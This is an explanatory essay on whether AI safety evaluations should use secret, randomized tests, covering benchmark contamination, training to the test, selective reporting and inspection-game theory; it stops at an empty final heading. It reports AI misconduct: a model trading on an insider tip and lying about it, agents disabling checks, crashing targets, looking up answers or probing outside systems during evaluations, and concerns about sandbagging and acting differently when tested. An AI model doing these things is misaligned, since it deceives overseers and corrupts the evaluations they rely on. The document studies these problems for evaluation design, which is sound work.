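# Should AI safety evaluators keep their test distributions secret and randomized?

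## What can be hidden and what can be random in a test

An AI safety evaluation tests whether an AI system could cause serious harm and whether it is likely to. An evaluator gives the system questions, tasks or simulated situations, scores the responses, and infers how the system will act once people use it. Evaluators can publish the test in advance, as many researchers do with the public question sets called benchmarks. They can also keep it secret and pick its questions at random, so that nobody can prepare for the particular questions that come up. Evaluators have not settled how much of a test to hide, and the answer depends on which part they would hide and from whom.

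### Safety evaluations and the decisions that rest on them

Developers test their own models before release, and government institutes and independent groups such as METR and Apollo Research also test them. The UK government's AI Safety Institute (2024), renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, listed four methods it uses. The simplest is an automated set of questions about a dangerous subject. In red-teaming, experts interact with a model to look for harmful abilities and ways around its safeguards. Uplift studies measure how much more a model helps someone with a harmful task than existing tools such as internet search do. Agent evaluations test systems that plan and act over many steps, using tools such as a web browser.

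Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety plan that ties decisions to evaluations. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes the reasoning these plans share. The evaluator first works out how a system could cause harm. Testing the harm itself would be dangerous, so the evaluator designs proxy tasks and tries to get the model to do them. If the model succeeds, the developer responds, for example by holding back the release or halting training until it has dealt with the risk. If the model fails, the developer concludes that it probably lacks the dangerous ability and is safe to deploy. This last inference is fragile because it holds only if any system that could do the dangerous task could also do the proxy, the evaluator has drawn out everything the model can do, and the model has not underperformed on purpose. A government institute may evaluate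 models without deciding whether to release them. In 2024 the AI Safety Institute wrote that it did not aim to designate any system as safe, and that release decisions were not its responsibility.

Evaluations of this kind test capability, meaning what a system can do. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) cites a philosophical definition under which a system has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task when it "tried". Other evaluations test behavior, which researchers call propensity, meaning what a system tends to do when it has several options. A developer may run both kinds. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) includes tests on virology and human pathogens, where the model did about as well as human experts, and honesty tests that check for answers contradicting what the model learned in training. Apollo Research built a behavior test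 for a government summit in 2023. The researchers put a language model in charge of a simulated share portfolio, told it that insider trading was illegal, put it under pressure and then gave it an inside tip. The model traded on the tip 70% of the time, and frequently lied when its manager asked about it.

An evaluator needs to test both capability and propensity. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) explains that a capability makes a harm possible, while a propensity affects how likely it is. Neither kind of test can replace the other, since *PropensityBench* (2025) reports that a model's general capability is largely independent of its propensity to act safely.

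The difference also changes what it means to game a test, that is, to improve the result without improving the property the test should measure. On an ordinary skill test, the developer wants a high score, and a model can get one by memorizing the answers. On a test of dangerous capability, the developer wants a low score, and the worry is sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. Memorized answers would make the model look more dangerous, but a developer who had the questions could train a model to fail those specific questions. On a behavior test, the developer wants good conduct, and a model can produce it by behaving well only while it is being tested. Evidence that secrecy solves one of these problems is therefore weak evidence that it solves the others.

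### The parts of a test

Truong, Wang and colleagues, in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?*, divide a benchmark into content and design. The content is everything an evaluator needs to run and score the test: the questions, the answer key, the rule for deciding whether a response matches the key, and the procedure for combining the scores into one number. The design is what the test is meant to measure and the evidence that its scores measure it.

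Truong and colleagues want evaluators to keep a test's content private but make its design public, and they cite the SAT, the American college admission exam, as a precedent. The College Board, which runs the exam, keeps current questions confidential but publishes the specifications and studies of how well scores predict college grades. An outsider can therefore dispute whether the SAT measures anything worthwhile without seeing the current questions. Truong and colleagues add that AI tests need stricter secrecy than exams. A student remembers little of an exam, whereas an evaluator who tests a model on a company's servers sends the company the full text of every question, which the company could log and later train on.

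Scoring rules belong with the content because developers can exploit them too. Chatbot Arena is a website where people compare anonymous answers from two models and vote for the better one. Its users constantly supply new prompts, so nobody can memorize the questions, but it ranks models by a fixed, public formula. Truong and colleagues count that formula as a weakness because a developer can optimize for whatever wins votes on the site.

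Besides the content and design of a test, an evaluator can hide the test distribution, which is the set of possible items together with the probability that the evaluator will use each one. The items in any one evaluation are a draw from that distribution. An evaluator can disclose part of the distribution and hide the rest. For example, it could announce that a fifth of its scenarios will concern cyberattacks without showing anyone a scenario, or publish ten thousand questions without revealing which ones it is more likely to use. An evaluator can also hide when it will run a test. A developer that gives an institute early access to a model knows roughly when the tests will run, but the institute can also test the model after release, when it need not give notice.

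Keeping a rule secret also differs from not having chosen it yet. Suppose an evaluator grades models on safety and needs a threshold for the top grade. It can fix the threshold and keep it secret, in which case developers will try to guess it, or it can tell developers that it has not chosen one yet. Truong and colleagues note that the two arrangements give developers different incentives. The first is closer to government practice. According to the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, its staff settle the tasks, the scoring protocols and a draft of the report before they start work on a model, and they look for ways to earn the developer's trust in the results without revealing their full methodology.

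The AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from an international group of government evaluators, distinguishes the public, trusted bodies such as other governments, and the developer of the system. It gives several reasons for withholding material, which apply to different audiences. Evaluators should keep detailed questions about biological or nuclear weapons from the public because they could help an attacker. They should also keep successful jailbreaks, which are prompts that defeat a model's safeguards, from the public, but the developer may need to see them to repair the model. The danger with ordinary test questions is contamination, which means that test items or their answers are present in a model's training data, so it is most important to withhold these questions from the developer.

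Secrecy also comes in degrees. The network favors openness by default but recommends withholding part of each dataset to guard against contamination. That part probably has to be large, because developers can use released questions to generate similar ones for training. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), a simulation study, represents the practice of 2024 and 2025 as a mixture of eight public benchmarks, three partly private ones and two fully private ones. It also separately simulates two kinds of private test, one that gives each skill the same weight as the public version and one that changes the weights. The second kind measures something slightly different from the public version, and outsiders could notice this only if the test's design were public.

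### Four combinations of secrecy and randomness

Secrecy is about who knows the test items, and randomness is about whether the items change from one evaluation to the next. An evaluator can choose either without the other.

HELM, a suite of 42 scenarios from Stanford, is public and stays fixed between updates. Its makers publish the prompts, the models' outputs and the scoring scripts, so anyone can repeat the evaluation or train on it. The Face Recognition Vendor Test of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is secret and fixed. In 2006 NIST tested every company's software on the same sequestered data, and it often keeps its test data secret even after an evaluation has ended. Using the same data for everyone makes the comparison fair, but a fixed hidden set can become less secret with use, because several developers could pool the scores of their various models and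 infer what it contains.

The *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* (2026), a capability test in electrical engineering, shows how an evaluator can publish its method and still test on unseen problems. It has 41 families of public problems. Instead of storing secret problems, it uses a program called a generator to redraw a public problem's numbers, such as the load on a network or the location of a fault. A random seed, the program's starting number, determines the result. The generator accepts a new problem only if a reference program can solve it, the scoring program confirms the solution, and no small change to that solution would score higher. Anyone can read how the generator works, but only the operator knows the seed, and the operator publishes only overall results because a single solved case would give away its answer. In June 2026, three agents attempted both kinds of problem. Each scored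 at least as high on the new problems as on the public ones, so there was no sign of memorization. The case for the generator therefore rests on the expectation that future models will have trained on the public set.

A test generator is easy to trust when a program can compute the right answer, but this is rarely possible for behavior tests. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) presents a public tool from the developer Anthropic in which one language model invents scenarios around a chosen behavior, such as sabotage or flattery of a deluded user, and another, the judge, scores the results. Two runs with the same settings produce different scenarios, but the measured rate of the behavior generally varies little between runs. The scores depend on how well the judge rates the transcripts. On a sample of 40, the best judge model's scores had a correlation of 0.86 with human scores.

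An evaluator can also combine secrecy with randomness by generating new questions for each test from secret templates. The same model may then score differently on two attempts. Developers can prepare for less under each successive arrangement.

| Combination | Example | What a developer can prepare for |
|---|---|---|
| Public and fixed | HELM | The exact questions |
| Secret and fixed | NIST's face recognition test | The general type of question, plus whatever earlier scores give away |
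| Public generator, random draws | *Power Systems Agent Benchmark* | Anything the generator can produce |
| Secret and random | New questions from undisclosed templates | The stated purpose of the test |

If the developer learns a random draw before the test, it is not random from the developer's side, as Truong and colleagues observe. Even the most open generator therefore needs a seed that stays private until the test is over. Whether preparing for a public generator counts as gaming depends on the generator's range. Training a model to solve every problem that a broad generator could produce more or less teaches it the skill, while training it on a narrow generator teaches it only to solve that generator's problems.

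### Two parties that can game a test

Developers are the more familiar source of test gaming. In *Leaderboard Incentives*, Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) model benchmarking as a game in which a benchmark's designer moves first and competing developers then decide where to direct the later stages of training. Developers direct that training toward influential benchmarks, a practice nicknamed "benchmaxxing".

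The model can game a test too, whatever its developer intends. NIST warns evaluators about reward hacking, in which a model in training converges on an unintended shortcut that earns a high reward. Such a model may also exploit loopholes in an evaluation. Kovarik, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour*, argue that evaluators must also allow for systems that understand their circumstances and reason strategically about them. But a model can game a test without scheming. *The Argument*, an undated essay from Kovarik's research programme, compares the process to the evolution of weeds that resemble crops. Farmers pull up the weeds they recognize, and the ones that look like wheat survive. Training can likewise favor whatever behavior passes the test.

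Hiding test questions from a developer may not stop its model from behaving differently when tested, because the model still has to process the questions. In the pilot described in *Double Blind Evals* (2026), researchers from Google, the benchmark organization MLCommons and three other bodies ran Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on private safety questions inside a secure enclave, a hardware-protected computing environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. This kept the questions hidden from Google and the model's weights, the numbers that training produces, hidden from the evaluators. But if training had left Gemini with a habit of answering more carefully whenever a prompt resembled a safety test, the enclave would have made no difference. Conversely, a developer who obtained a test scenario could train on it even if it were so lifelike that no model would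 recognize it as a test.

### The argument for secret, randomized testing

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to declare and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. Evaluators who keep their tests secret and random also rely on assumptions, and these evaluators' argument has five premises.

1. *A system can pass a known test without having the property tested.* If this were false, a developer who trained for an announced safety test would simply end up with a safer system, and evaluators would have no reason to hide anything. The premise supports hiding questions and answers. It gives no reason to hide what the test is for.

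2. *An evaluator who cannot test everything does better by being unpredictable.* Truong, Wang and colleagues, in a separate paper on incentives, start from the fact that evaluators can cover only some of the abilities that matter to society, while developers often have private tests of their own. They propose randomized evaluation as a way to make developers train for a broader range of tasks. This supports hiding the draw, and leaves open whether an evaluator should publish the odds.

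3. *The evaluator can keep the test secret for long enough.* The organizers of a 2026 session at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, put the hopeful version: if a model cannot train on a benchmark that it has never seen, contamination becomes impossible by design. That is correct for as long as the secret holds. *The Argument* regards secrecy as temporary at best, because capable systems can infer an evaluator's methods from indirect evidence. How long is enough depends on the purpose. A test for a single release needs weeks of secrecy, and a test that tracks progress over a decade needs the decade.

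4. *A model cannot recognize a test that it has never seen.* A question can be new to a model and still look like a test. *The Argument* adds a harder objection, which is that a model need not spot tests at all if it can tell when a situation is real, for instance from the live data that it needs for its work. The premise carries most weight for tests of behavior and of dangerous capability, where a model might act differently under observation.

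5. *The gain outweighs the cost in errors, repeatability and trust.* On one newly generated problem in the *Power Systems Agent Benchmark*, all three agents gave the same answer and the scoring program marked all three wrong. The agents were right, and the program had a bug. Outsiders have little chance of catching such a mistake in a test that they cannot read.

An evaluator can accept some of the five and reject others. If secrets leak quickly, drawing new test items from a large public generator still keeps developers from memorizing answers. If models can tell a test from ordinary use, secrecy still prevents training on the answer key, but good behavior on the test is much weaker evidence of how a model will behave after release.

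## How announced tests are gamed

The argument for secret tests starts from the premise that a system can pass a known test without having the property tested. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary capability benchmarks, whose questions anyone can download. There are four ways a score on such a benchmark can rise without an improvement in the ability it is meant to measure. Test items can get into a model's training data. Developers can train a model on the type of task in the test, or try many versions of a model and report only the best result. A model that works with tools can also look up the answers or trick the scoring program during the test. Hiding the items works well against some of these but hardly at all against others.

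### Test items in training data

Companies train language models on text from much of the public web, so benchmarks can end up in the training data unintentionally. Developers try to prevent this by deleting passages that share long runs of words with known benchmarks. *BAITBENCH* (2026), a study of AI agents that take shortcuts, cites research showing that this filter misses paraphrased test questions and datasets derived from a benchmark without copying it word for word. Leakage appears to be common. *Double Blind Evals* cites a 2024 study by Xu and colleagues that found strong evidence of leaked benchmark data in roughly half of 31 models. *Benchmarking is Broken* (Wohnig, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) cites an audit in which GPT-4 supplied hidden answers from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, 57% of the time, well above chance.

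Leaked items matter only if they raise the score. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, measured this effect by deliberately adding test problems to models' training text. They trained small language models from scratch in five sizes, from 34 million to 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). For each size, they trained separate models with 0 to 3,162 copies of MATH, a set of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, in the training text. They then gave every model the MATH test.

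Up to ten copies of the test in the training text barely changed the scores. The scores jumped at around a hundred copies, about 2% of the largest model's training text. Larger models gained more from any given number of copies, judging by how well they predicted the reference solutions. The gains did not reflect mathematical skill, since scores fell back to the level of uncontaminated models, close to zero, when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers.

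A finer measure picked up the effect of a single copy. The measure is the loss, which records how badly a model predicts the text of the correct solutions. Schaeffer and colleagues fitted it with a curve:

L(C, R) = E(R) + C₀(R) · C^(−α(R))

Here C is the computing power spent on training, R is the number of copies, and E(R) is the loss that would remain no matter how much computing power a developer spent. E fell from 3.594 with no copies to 0.0347 with 316. Almost every model trained on even one copy had a lower loss than the curve gives for a clean model with unlimited computing power. That comparison extrapolates from very small models, so it is better evidence that one copy lowers the loss than of how much it would lower the loss in a commercial model.

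Other results from the same experiments make it hard to apply the numbers to larger systems. Further training on fresh text diluted the contamination, and the larger models lost their advantage more readily. Commercial developers train on far more text per parameter than Schaeffer and colleagues did, and their models can solve many of the problems without having memorized the answers. The experiments also produced a way to check for contamination without secret questions. It uses a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly a language model picks each word. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because one wrong word can stop a model from reproducing a memorized solution.

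Late in training, far fewer copies of the test questions can be enough to raise scores. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), researchers further trained an existing 7-billion-parameter model on 15,000 clean examples, and it averaged 42.5% across six benchmarks. When they instead trained the model on 10,000 clean examples plus three repetitions of the six benchmarks, it averaged 53.3%. Its score on the 2025 edition of AIME, a mathematics competition, was 40.0% rather than 21.7%. A third version, trained on 1.2 million clean examples, averaged 61.2% across the six benchmarks. About 1,200 leaked questions therefore produced more than half of the improvement that came from eighty times as much clean training data.

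These experiments show what contamination can do. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang, Da and colleagues at the data company Scale AI examined what it had done to models in use. The standard test of elementary mathematical reasoning was then GSM8K, a set of school word problems that OpenAI published in 2021. The researchers had people write 1,205 new problems of the same kind without help from any language model, and kept the new set, GSM1k, private.

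A lower score on GSM1k would be evidence of memorization only if its problems were no harder than those in GSM8K, so the researchers checked this in several ways. They showed people five problems, one of them from GSM1k, and asked which was the odd one out. People chose correctly 22% of the time, when guessing would have been right 20% of the time. In 15 minutes, people solved slightly more GSM1k problems than GSM8K problems. Two early models that had not trained on GSM8K did about equally well on both sets.

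Some models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems, and the Phi and Mistral families did worse on them at almost every size. Models that were more likely to reproduce GSM8K's text tended to drop further, but the relationship was loose (squared rank correlation of 0.36), so memorization was probably only part of the explanation. Phi-2 scored 6% lower on the new problems but still solved more than half of them, so even models with large drops had some real skill. The leading models of the time, including GPT-4, Claude and Gemini, showed little or no drop.

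Zhang and colleagues considered two explanations for the leading models' results. Strong models might generalize even if they had seen the test questions, or the leading developers might have filtered their data more carefully. They leaned toward generalization because Mistral's largest model was the only one in its family whose score did not drop, and Mistral was unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone.

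Later evidence also counts against careful filtering. In February 2026 OpenAI examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software repair tasks that it had curated in 2024 from public Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how one model questioned three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, about each task for up to 15 turns. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original programmer's fix or exact details of the task description.

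Mistakes in the benchmark made the memorization easier to see. Engineers working for OpenAI reviewed 138 tasks that an earlier model often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some hidden checks required a function with a particular name that the task description never mentioned. A solver that had not seen the solution would fail such a task almost every time. GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one case it wrote in its reasoning when the project had introduced the unmentioned feature. OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark, stopped reporting them, and asked other developers to do the same. The research group Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its SWE-bench Verified page. OpenAI first recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a successor but withdrew the recommendation in July 2026 because,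 according to its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, about 30% of the tasks were broken.

SWE-bench Verified also shows a limit of secrecy. Its fixes were in public code repositories before anyone made a test from them. Even if OpenAI had kept its list of 500 tasks secret, the fixes could still have been in models' training data. Withholding a test prevents contamination only when its items are also new. OpenAI now says it will invest in benchmarks whose tasks experts write privately.

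### Training for the type of task

Developers can prepare for a test without seeing any of its items. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* (2024), Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt call this training on the test task and do not consider it malpractice. For example, a developer might add question-and-answer exercises to a model's training text, or choose the mixture of training data that gives the best benchmark scores.

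The researchers collected 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had training to follow instructions, and scored them on MMLU and GSM8K. They divided the models at November 2023, around the time when developers' technical reports began to mention such practices. Newer models often have more computing power behind them, so the researchers fitted an equation that allows for it:

A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r + ε

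A is a model's accuracy, C is the computing power used to train it, and r is the accuracy of random guessing. Once log C passes the threshold c, accuracy rises above r at rate α. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, and ε is noise. The number of interest is θ, the newer models' advantage at equal computing power, which was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all the models on the same material before testing them again. They used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU and about 600,000 mathematics exercises for GSM8K. The older models improved greatly, some from the level of guessing, while the newer ones gained little. The advantage θ shrank and was no longer statistically significant.

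Leaked test items could have produced the original gap, but two further experiments make that less likely. When the researchers gave the practice to only some of the older models, those models pulled ahead of the rest by about as much as the newer models had. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, newer models showed no advantage until the researchers rewrote the questions in MMLU's multiple-choice format. The content of the questions was the same, so the newer models were probably better at the format rather than more familiar with the answers.

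Whether this kind of practice counts as gaming depends on what the test is for. Someone who works through 600,000 mathematics exercises may well get better at mathematics. The study's firmer conclusion is that comparing two models is misleading when only one has practiced for the test.

Withholding the items does little to prevent this, because a developer only needs to know what type of task to expect. For example, *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes 1,535 training tasks for agents that work through a computer's command line. The paper compares these tasks with 3,251 items from 12 groups of benchmarks, including a well-known test of command-line work, to find exact matches, near-duplicates and items with a similar meaning. Such a check can catch copied questions, but it does not remove thousands of hours of practice on the same kind of work, and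 is not meant to.

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recommend giving every model the same practice before the test, which is the opposite of secrecy. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2025), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, report that this also brings the rankings from different benchmarks into closer agreement. The method requires suitable training data and the ability to train the model, which outside evaluators often lack. Where they have both, it suits tests of dangerous capability, because the evaluator wants to know the most that a model can do. It would ruin a test of behavior, because training every model to act well in the test scenarios would erase the differences that the test was supposed to find. Evaluators testing behavior may therefore have to vary the types of scenario or keep them undisclosed, as well as hiding the individual scenarios.

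### Reporting the best of many attempts

The prompts on the voting site Chatbot Arena change constantly, so developers cannot memorize them, but some found another way to raise their scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined data on about 2 million votes and 243 models and found that the site had let a few companies privately test several versions of a model and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4 in 2025. Google had 10 private versions on the site in the first three months of that year, and academic laboratories had none.

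A developer who submits several versions of a model and reports only the highest rating will, on average, report a higher rating than a single version would get, even if the versions are equally good. This happens because a measured rating is the model's true rating plus some luck, which depends on who votes and what they ask. If luck follows a normal distribution, the best of 27 identical models would on average score about two standard deviations above their true rating.

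Singh and colleagues tested this on the live site by submitting the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, with four other companies' models in between. Each rating had a margin of error of around 20 points, so the gap could easily be due to chance, and a developer who could discard the lower score would have gained four places by luck alone. Two slightly different versions of a larger model received 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. The researchers also simulated the advantage, but the paper gives inconsistent figures, about 100 points for ten versions in one passage and about 50 points for twenty in another. Most of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the site. They disclosed this, and the experiment with identical models does not depend on trusting their motives.

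Repeated testing also gives developers training data, because a company that runs its own model receives the prompts that visitors send to it. When Cohere went from testing one private version to three, its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the site's data. They also trained a model with varying amounts of Arena data and tested it on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resemble the site's. Raising the share of Arena data in training from zero to 70% raised the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefit on other tasks.

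Keeping questions secret does not prevent selective reporting, since a developer can choose the best of 27 scores without knowing any of the questions. A reporting rule can prevent it. Singh and colleagues want the site to publish every score permanently and limit each company to a set number of private versions, for example three at a time. Retesting the winning version with new, randomly drawn prompts and new voters would solve part of the problem. The version would probably not get lucky again, but it would keep any real fit to voters' tastes.

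A developer with unlimited attempts could do the same with a hidden safety test, running it on many versions of a model and releasing the one with the fewest bad answers, even though some versions would do well by chance. Wohnig and colleagues point out that AI tests are supervised far less than professional exams, and that developers can try as often as they like and report only the results that suit them, often within current norms. They propose combining secret questions with a supervised setting in which the testing software records and signs every result.

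### Cheating during the test

An agent that can search the web and run programs can use those tools to get around a test. In 2025 Hamin and Edelman, of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, described cheating that the center found by searching its past evaluation records with an AI tool. They divided the cheating into two types. In solution contamination, a model finds information that gives away the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the automatic scoring to get credit without doing the task as intended.

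Successful cheating was rare on most of the tests. Models found answers online in at least 0.3% of runs on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises. On SWE-bench Verified, they obtained later versions of the code, which contained the fix, in at least 0.1% of runs, and disabled the checks on their work in at least 0.2%. The rate was much higher, at least 4.8%, on a test CAISI lists as internal, which asks models to exploit a specific security flaw. In those runs, models crashed the target server instead, and the scoring program counted this as success. They didn't use a leaked answer, so keeping the test secret would not have prevented this.

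Looking up answers can raise scores more when a benchmark is easy to find. NIST cites tests by Scale AI in which models searched for the benchmark questions online. Performance fell by about 15% when Scale AI blocked Hugging Face, which hosts many public benchmarks. NIST also describes an experiment by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, who made versions of common tests that were impossible to pass honestly. Some leading models cheated in most cases, and more capable models generally cheated more.

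The AI Security Institute (AISI) looked for cheating in its hacking tests in July 2026. The tests ask a model to find a hidden string in a simulated computer system, within stated rules. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as any action that breaks those rules or goes outside the task to reach the goal by a shortcut. All five models tested attempted to cheat. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI ran each model 475 times. Attempts occurred in 14.1% of runs for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. These figures are lower bounds because the monitoring program can miss attempts. They also include failed attempts, so they are not comparable with CAISI's rates of successful cheating.

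The institute saw no clear link between a model's capability and how often it tried to cheat. This need not contradict the experiment with impossible tests. Those tests can only be passed by cheating, so a more capable model has more chance to show skill at cheating, whereas the institute's tasks normally have an honest solution. A configuration error did make one of the institute's tasks impossible. The model then ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's own systems, which set off a security alert but did no damage.

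Hiding a test's items would prevent only part of what the two institutes saw:

| What the model did | Who reported it | Would hidden items prevent it? |
|---|---|---|
| Searched the web for a published solution | CAISI and AISI | Yes, if the task and its answer have never been online |
| Obtained a later version of the code that contained the fix | CAISI | Only if the task does not come from public code |
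| Disabled the checks on its work | CAISI | No |
| Crashed the target instead of exploiting the intended flaw | CAISI | No |
| Probed the testing software for the answer, or attacked a system outside the task | AISI | No |

Random selection does not help with the last three either, because every new task that runs on the same software has the same loopholes. Asking the model afterward is unreliable. The five models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and their written reasoning often did not mention it. The institute therefore reads the transcripts behind every capability result it publishes, and says that to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results. Reading transcripts takes time that evaluators may not have before a release. The institute notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

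### How far the evidence reaches

Inflated scores can still rank models correctly. Zhang and colleagues modeled GSM1k on a 2019 study by Recht and colleagues, who rebuilt the test sets of two image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Accuracy fell on the new images, but the models stayed in almost the same order, so years of work on the public versions had not misled researchers about which methods were better. A correct ranking may be enough for a buyer who wants the best model, but a safety decision usually depends on whether one particular model has crossed a fixed line. That decision can be wrong if every model's score is ten points too high, even though the ranking is correct.

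The small gaps that Zhang and colleagues found for leading models are harder to dismiss, and the results of the three agents that did no worse on new electrical engineering problems than on public ones support the same conclusion. But the leading models had nearly mastered GSM8K by 2024, and a model that can solve a problem gains little from having seen it before. Memorized answers help most on problems a model could not otherwise solve, such as the 31 nearly impossible tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Evaluators of dangerous capabilities are often interested in such problems, just beyond what earlier models could do.

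When a test of dangerous capabilities leaks by accident, the resulting error is on the side of caution, because memorized or looked-up answers make a model seem more dangerous than it is. Leaks are a bigger problem for behavior tests, because training on leaked prompts could teach a model to give the approved response to those prompts and little more.

Nearly all the measurements of these effects come from capability tests. Researchers have published few comparisons of how the same models respond to public safety prompts and to unseen ones of the same kind. The pilot in *Double Blind Evals* ran private safety prompts on a Google model, but its purpose was to show that the secure enclave worked. Safety researchers could copy the design of GSM1k by writing new prompts to the specification of a public safety test, confirming that people cannot tell the two sets apart, and comparing the rates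 of harmful answers. A higher rate on the new prompts would be evidence of training to the public set. Equal rates would be harder to interpret, because a model that recognizes it is being tested may behave well on both sets.

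## Why inspectors randomize

Besides keeping its questions out of training data, an evaluator has to choose which areas to test. No institute can check a new model for every harm it might cause, and a developer who knows which areas will go untested can skip the safety work there. The second premise of the argument for secret, randomized testing is that an evaluator in this position does better by being unpredictable. Game theorists worked out the reasoning in the 1960s for arms control, where a government might break a treaty and inspectors could check only some of its activities. Their results strongly support randomness but give much weaker support to secrecy.

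### The inspection game

An inspection game is a mathematical model of an inspector with limited resources and an inspected party who might gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 1995) traces the subject to studies of arms control and disarmament. Researchers have since applied it to tax audits, fare dodging and pollution.

The simplest version can be applied to an AI evaluation, here with invented numbers. Suppose a developer has promised to train a model to refuse help with cyberattacks, and a government institute may or may not test this thoroughly. The developer's payoff is 0 if it keeps the promise, 1 if it breaks the promise undetected, because it saves work, and −4 if the institute detects the violation, perhaps because the release is delayed. Testing lowers the institute's payoff by 1, and an undetected violation lowers it by 10. Assume for now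 that a test always detects a violation, and that a violation does no harm once detected.

| | Developer complies | Developer violates |
|---|---|---|
| Institute tests | Institute −1, developer 0 | Institute −1, developer −4 |
| Institute does not test | Institute 0, developer 0 | Institute −10, developer +1 |

No predictable plan is stable here. If the developer expects a test, it will comply, but then the test is a waste of money and the institute would prefer to skip it. If the institute skips the test, the developer does better by violating, and then the institute wants to test. In the only stable outcome, or Nash equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with odds such that neither could gain by changing its own.

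Let p be the probability that the institute tests. A developer who violates gains 1 with probability 1 − p and loses 4 with probability p, so it expects

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

The developer's expected payoff from violating is zero, the same as for complying, when the institute tests with probability p = 0.2. The institute's losses determine q, the probability that the developer violates. The institute's expected loss is 10q if it skips the test and 1 if it runs it, and these are equal when q = 0.1. So the institute tests a fifth of the time, the developer violates a tenth of the time, and the institute's expected loss is 1.

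The penalty does not appear in the calculation of q, so a harsher penalty reduces how often the institute needs to test but not how often the developer violates. If the penalty rose from 4 to 9, the institute would need to test only a tenth of the time, but the developer would still violate a tenth of the time.

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) solves a similar game for ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger gains nothing from dodging the fare once the fine multiplied by the chance of a check equals the fare, so with a fine of twenty times the fare, inspectors would need to check one passenger in twenty. In equilibrium, the fines exactly cover the cost of the checks. The actual rate of checks in Munich was close to the equilibrium rate, yet the city treasurer complained in 1997 that the fines brought in only about half of what the inspectors cost. Avenhaus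 suggests that the inspectors did not sufficiently account for differences in when and how often passengers travel, and that regular fare dodgers often recognized the inspectors before the inspectors could reach them, which made the checks less random for these passengers.

### The advantage of announcing the odds

In the game so far, each side has to guess what the other will do. Michael Maschler showed in 1966 that the inspector does better by moving first, announcing the odds of an inspection and binding itself to them. Game theorists call this strategic commitment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) gives a general proof.

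Suppose the institute announces that it will test with probability 0.21. A developer who violates expects 1 − 5 × 0.21 = −0.05, which is worse than the 0 it gets from complying, so it always complies. The institute tests 21% of the time and suffers no violations. Its expected loss falls from 1 to 0.21, and it could get closer to 0.2 by lowering the probability of testing further. The developer is no worse off, since it also expected 0 in the equilibrium without an announcement.

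| What the institute does | What the developer does | Institute's expected cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never tests | Always violates | 10 |
| Tests at random without committing itself | Violates 10% of the time | 1 |
| Announces odds of 0.19 | Always violates | 8.29 |
| Announces odds of 0.21 | Always complies | 0.21 |
| Announces odds of 0.30 | Always complies | 0.30 |
| Announces that it will always test | Always complies | 1 |

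Setting the probability of a test slightly too low is much worse for an institute than setting it too high. At an announced probability of 0.19, violating is worth a little more than complying, and a developer who knows this will violate every time. An institute that sets the probability ten percentage points too high wastes a tenth of a test, while one that sets it one point too low faces a loss of 8.29, more than eight times its loss if it had announced nothing. An inspector who is unsure of the threshold should therefore leave a wide margin above it.

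The institute also has to be bound by the probability it announces. Once the developer complies, the tests find no violations, and the institute could save money by secretly skipping a few. A developer who suspects this will start violating again. In von Stengel's version, a roulette wheel or similar device decides in each period whether an inspection takes place, and the inspected party can verify the odds. Without such a device, the developer has to trust the institute to keep paying for tests that it expects to find nothing.

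### Inspections that the other side can count

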